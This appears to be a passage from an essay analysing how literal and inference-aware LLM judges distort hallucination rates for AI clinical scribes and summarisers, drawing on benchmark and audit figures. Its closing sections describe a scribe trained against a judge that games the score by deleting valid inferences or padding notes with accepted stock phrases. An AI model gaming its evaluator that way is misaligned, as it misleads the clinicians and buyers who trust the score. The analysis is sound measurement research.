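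But a literal judge's specificity falls as a writer makes more valid inferences, because the judge flags them. In the 100-note experiment, the judge flagged at least 248 of every 896 claims that the annotators accepted, so its specificity was at most about 72% if the annotators were right. A scribe that wrote in the same style and invented nothing would still have had about 28% of its claims flagged.

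### Two invented writers

In this hypothetical example, two scribes each write 100 claims about the same visits, and a literal judge flags every fabrication and every valid inference.

| | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 4 | 2 |
| Valid inferences | 5 | 25 |
| Claims the source states | 91 | 73 |
| True rate | 4% | 2% |
| Literal judge's specificity | 94.8% | 74.5% |
| Literal rate | 9% | 27% |

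Writer B fabricates half as much as Writer A but scores three times as high. Correcting the scores would help only if the correction allowed for each writer's style. If a hospital measured the judge's specificity on Writer A's notes and used it to correct Writer B's score, it would estimate that 23% of Writer B's claims were fabricated, when the true figure is 2%.

The example assumes that all the inferences are valid. If a share x of them are wrong, Writer A has 4 + 5x bad claims and Writer B has 2 + 25x. The two are equal when x is 10%. Above that, Writer A has fewer bad claims, and the literal judge ranks the writers correctly. An error rate of 10% is quite possible, since the second judge accepted an inference in the stomach-pain note that stated an unconfirmed ulcer as fact.

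### Rankings that change with benign additions

The same thing happened with real models in Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*. They had ten models summarise the same 66 short passages, choosing passages on which automatic hallucination detectors often disagreed. Human annotators then marked each questionable piece of text with one of three labels:

- Unwanted: the passage contradicts it, or nothing supports it.
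- Benign: it is missing from the passage, but general knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries with at least one such label. The table shows how five models' rates, and their ranks among all ten, depend on which labels are counted.

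| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% (6th) | 70.5% (6th) | 80.3% (6th) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7th) | 73.8% (7th) | 78.7% (5th) |

The share of summaries with unwanted content was almost 15 percentage points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for Phi-3-mini. Claude does worse when benign additions also count, because benign text was the worst thing annotators found in 21% of its summaries, compared with 5% of Phi-3-mini's.

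These models are long out of date, and the passages were unusually hard. The final five-point gap between Claude and Phi-3-mini amounts to only about three summaries, so their order could easily be due to chance. Most of the ranking barely changed, and Command-R came last under every counting method Bao and colleagues used. The effect is largest for models that add an unusual amount of true background, as expected from the formula.

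A reader can use general knowledge to confirm a benign addition to a news summary, but not a clinical inference about one patient. So the result shows how rankings can change, without establishing how often they would change for scribes.

Tamber and colleagues used these annotated summaries to build and test a judge, FaithJudge. It caught 81% of the summaries labelled unwanted and passed 87% of those annotators considered fully consistent, but it passed only 50 of the 84 benign summaries (60%). If benign additions are acceptable, the judge's specificity therefore falls as a model adds more of them. At that 60% pass rate, benign additions would raise Claude's score by nearly nine points and Phi-3-mini's by two.

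FaithJudge's published accuracy of 84% doesn't reflect this problem, because the test left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. Tamber and colleagues reasonably excluded them because annotators often disagreed about these labels. A leaderboard can't do the same, because nobody has labelled the new models' summaries. FaithJudge has to classify each one as consistent or hallucinated, and the leaderboard counts the result.

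Judging by the descriptions in the same paper, two other public leaderboards also had no separate category for benign additions as of 2025. Vectara, where most of Tamber's team worked, ranked more than 130 models by the share of their summaries that a small trained detector flagged. FACTS Grounding used a panel of three judge models, which doesn't solve the problem if all three penalise the same harmless additions.

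Tamber and colleagues also checked how well the automatic rankings matched the annotators'. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order in six, a clear improvement on the 16 reversed by Vectara's older leaderboard. However, the annotators' ranking in this comparison counted benign additions as hallucinations, so a judge could do well by penalising them.

### When "strict" means the opposite

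In medicine, the best evidence on how much the rule for counting errors affects the error rate comes from Fox and colleagues' August 2026 audit of three commercial scribes. Claude Opus 5 searched each of the 565 notes twelve times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. Filtering for importance left 5,898. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, with a third model deciding when they disagreed, and 618 remained.

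To measure the instruction's effect, the team had Claude re-review 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, and changed only the review instruction and its closing question.

| Reviewer and instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
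| Claude, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Claude upheld 121 alleged errors under the strict instruction and 1,023 under the lenient one. It rejected none of those 121 under the lenient instruction. Changing the model had a much smaller effect, and adding a second model with a tiebreak made almost no difference.

The word "strict" is confusing here because the reviewer is strict with the accusation, not with the note. The instruction is to refute an alleged error "if at all defensible". Acceptable defences include paraphrase, clinical synonyms, normal documentation habits and justified clinical inference, and a reviewer who is unsure should reject the accusation. A literal judge does the reverse, treating paraphrases and inferences as grounds for a flag:

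| | Who gets the benefit of the doubt | Effect of more strictness on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Literal judge | The accusation | Raises it |
| The audit's strict reviewer | The note | Lowers it |

Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer upholds anything a reasonable colleague would want corrected before the note enters the record, even if it is minor or arguable. The effect is closer to literal checking, but the instruction covers missing and misplaced content as well as unsupported claims.

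The audit can't show which instruction gives the right rate. A physician on the team judged 20 of 21 surviving errors genuine, along with all nine rejected candidates in the sample. An outside clinician, who checked a separate sample, judged all 12 surviving errors and all four rejected candidates genuine. The panel had rated these rejected candidates important, so it is probably discarding some real errors. Alternatively, clinicians may tend to agree with any proposed error they are asked to check, since these two disagreed with only one of the 46 they saw.

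The instruction also affects which errors get counted. The panel upheld 4.3% of the sampled allegations that text was under the wrong heading, while Claude upheld 88.5% of them under the lenient instruction. Across the full audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of alleged errors in doses and other values, but only 4.5% of allegations that a plan or possibility was recorded as done or definite. Listing an unconfirmed ulcer as a diagnosis is an error of this second kind, so the headline figure of 31.3% of notes may leave out many such errors.

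The order of the products also changed with the instruction. Under the strict instruction, the share of alleged errors upheld was about 4.5 times as high for Scribe C as for Scribe A. Under the lenient instruction, Scribe B had the highest share, and the gap between the highest and lowest was 16%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly for this reason. These are shares of alleged errors, so the 79.0% figure does not measure what percentage of a note is wrong.

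### Published rates and what they count

Other published rates for clinical notes differ by a similar amount, but the studies also differ in several ways. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check notes sentence by sentence. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, had specialists mark hallucination as present or absent in a whole note. Medical Economics (2026) describes an evaluation in which 31 physicians reviewed notes that a scribe had drafted for them. The table also repeats the two rates that Fox and colleagues cite from the five-country vendor study by Bergman, Liu and colleagues.

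| Notes | Unit | What counted | Who checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | Content without evidence in the transcript | Two doctors, and a senior one for splits | 1.47% |
| AI, Medical Economics | Note | Hallucination | The physicians using the scribe | 11.5% |
| Physician-written, Palm and colleagues | Note | Hallucination | Two specialists | 20% |
| AI, Palm and colleagues | Note | Hallucination | Two specialists | 31% |
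| AI, Bergman and colleagues | Note | Error | Clinicians without assistance | 6.2% |
| AI, Bergman and colleagues | Note | Error | Automated reviewer | 24.4% |
| AI, Fox and colleagues | Note | Verified error of any kind, including omissions | Panel of AI models | 31.3% |

The lowest and highest figures in the table are closer than they look. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, which had about 29 sentences each. If the errors were spread randomly across the notes, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The actual share could be lower, because errors may cluster in a few notes, but it can't be more than 42%.

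The writing model in that study also had unusually strict instructions. The printed prompts limit it to what the transcript explicitly mentions, and one rules out linking a condition to a cause unless the physician did so. A model following these instructions will produce few disputable inferences. The low rate therefore reflects well on that setup but is a poor guide to scribes that fill in a differential diagnosis.

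The 20% for physician-written notes is a useful baseline. Palm and colleagues, most of whom worked at the scribe company Suki, had one specialist in each field write notes from recordings of 97 visits. These doctors had never met the patients, so they couldn't have added things they saw in the room. They may have misheard or misremembered things, but the reviewers probably also counted some ordinary clinical inference as hallucination.

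The 11-point difference between the doctors and the software is more informative than either rate, because the same reviewers assessed both without knowing which was which. It may still exaggerate the software's tendency to invent, because the reviewers found the AI notes more thorough and less succinct, and a longer note has more claims that could be wrong.

The formula gives two very different explanations for Bergman's two rates. If 6.2% is the true rate, the automated reviewer wrongly flagged at least 19% of the good notes. If 24.4% is the true rate and the clinicians raised no false alarms, they found only about a quarter of the notes with errors. Bergman's team deliberately chose detectors that differed in sensitivity, and reporting both results is more honest than picking one.

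A common method would make such rates easier to compare, but *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the studies it reviewed had used an established, published validation framework.

### Whether a literal score can compare writers

The objection to using literal scores for comparison can be set out as an argument:

1. A literal judge flags fabrications, but also valid claims that depart from what the source states.
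2. The more interpretation a task needs, the more such valid claims a good writer makes.
3. Writers given the same task interpret to different degrees.
4. Therefore, a lower literal score doesn't by itself show that a writer fabricates less.

The first premise follows from the rule, and the false flags in the 100-note experiment confirm it. The third premise has good evidence from news summaries. The share of summaries with only benign additions ranged from 5% to 21% across models given the same passages. Commercial scribes probably vary at least as much, since their makers choose different templates and levels of detail.

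The second premise is plausible but has less evidence. Restating a patient's history needs little interpretation, while writing an Assessment may need a lot. The low rate for the nurses' notes from Taiwan fits this pattern, but too much else differed for it to be good evidence. A better test would compare false flags in the Subjective and Assessment sections of the same notes, and Vachhani and colleagues already have the data to run it.

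Asgari and colleagues found serious hallucinations most often in the Plan, one of the sections that need the most interpretation. If fabrications and valid inferences are more common in the same sections, a literal score could still identify the riskier parts of a note, although it would exaggerate how much riskier they are.

Literal scores can compare two writers if they interpret to about the same degree, or if their rates of fabrication differ by more than their rates of inference. But a buyer who sees only the two scores can't tell whether either condition holds. Publishing the number of inferences separately would solve this. In the invented example, a hospital would learn much more from "2 fabrications and 25 inferences" than from "27%".

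Defenders of strictness can reasonably argue that even correct inferences add work for clinicians, who have to vouch for every statement that nobody made during the visit. Writer B's notes contain 27 such statements per hundred, compared with nine in Writer A's. A hospital whose doctors sign notes in a hurry might sensibly prefer Writer A, even though Writer B fabricates less.

A literal score is a fair estimate of how much of a note can't be confirmed from the transcript without interpretation. Calling it a hallucination rate is misleading, because readers will assume that the scribe made up 27% of what it wrote.

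### Where a literal score still works

A literal judge can still serve as a screen, but how well it works depends on the writer. For Writer A, four of the nine flags would be right, which most reviewers would tolerate. For Writer B, only two of the 27 would be right, and a reviewer might stop reading the flags before finding them.

An inference-aware second judge could reduce that work. A looser rule, applied perfectly, never adds flags, so the second judge would only have to check the claims that the literal judge flagged, which were about a third of the claims in the 100-note experiment. Real judges make mistakes, so someone would have to check how many fabrications the literal judge misses.

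The literal score is close to a true measure of faithfulness for tasks that allow no interpretation, such as copying a medication list, quoting a patient, or transcribing a nurse's dictation. These tasks involve hardly any valid inferences that a judge could wrongly flag, so specificity stays high for every writer. The score also works when a hospital has told its scribe to add nothing, as in the prompts Asgari and colleagues used. An unstated diagnosis then breaks the instruction even if it is medically sound, and the score measures how well the scribe complies.

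A hospital could also use the same judge and prompt to track one scribe over time. If the score jumps after a software update, something has changed, and someone should read the notes to find out what. The cause may be more fabrications, or only a new template that asks for a fuller Assessment.

### What a writer could learn from the score

A flawed score does more harm when developers use it to correct or train the writer. Suppose the maker of Writer B wants to lower its literal rate of 27%. Removing both fabrications leaves 25 flags among 98 claims, or 25.5%. Deleting every valid inference instead leaves two flags among 75 claims, or 2.7%. Deleting the inferences improves the score far more, but it makes the notes less useful and raises the true fabrication rate from 2% to 2.7%.

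Deleting inferences is also easier for a model to learn, because it only has to leave out whatever isn't stated in the source and doesn't need to know which inferences are sound. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model that just copied the article would technically avoid hallucinations. A scribe that pasted in the transcript would do equally well under a literal judge, but the result wouldn't be useful to a doctor.

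A separate check for missing content might limit the damage, but current checks are weak. Fox and colleagues improved on ordinary judges by listing the facts a transcript establishes and looking for each one in the note. Their pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both would probably miss the removal of an ulcer from an Assessment if the transcript never named it, because the list of facts wouldn't include it.

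To test for this harm directly, researchers could train one scribe against a literal judge and another against an inference-aware judge, then have clinicians compare what each leaves out. Neither Vachhani and colleagues nor Asgari and colleagues did this. Piya and Beheshti came closer with a repair loop that rewrites any sentence a strict judge rejects, but they didn't measure how much useful reasoning the rewriting removed.

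Some indirect evidence suggests that the harm is avoidable if the prompt also asks for completeness. Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts on 25 consultations. Both prompts banned anything not explicitly mentioned, but the second also asked for all important negative findings and let the model mark a problem as "suspected" or "unknown". Major omissions in the notes fell from 24 with the first prompt to 10 with the second, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. These omissions were of things somebody had said, so the result doesn't show what happens to unstated reasoning.

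In 22 consultations in the scribe audit, Scribe A left out a working diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud, which shows what excessive caution might look like. The clinician told one patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice for it and no diagnosis. Fox and colleagues attribute the omissions to the product's note format. Nothing links them to a literal judge, though such a judge wouldn't discourage them either.

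Training against an inference-aware judge creates a different incentive, which is to pad notes with claims the judge accepts. A note with four flagged claims out of forty has a rate of 10%. Adding ten stock phrases that the judge accepts, such as "alert, in no acute distress", lowers the rate to 8% without correcting anything. A literal judge would flag all ten phrases and raise the rate to 28%, which is more useful in this case.
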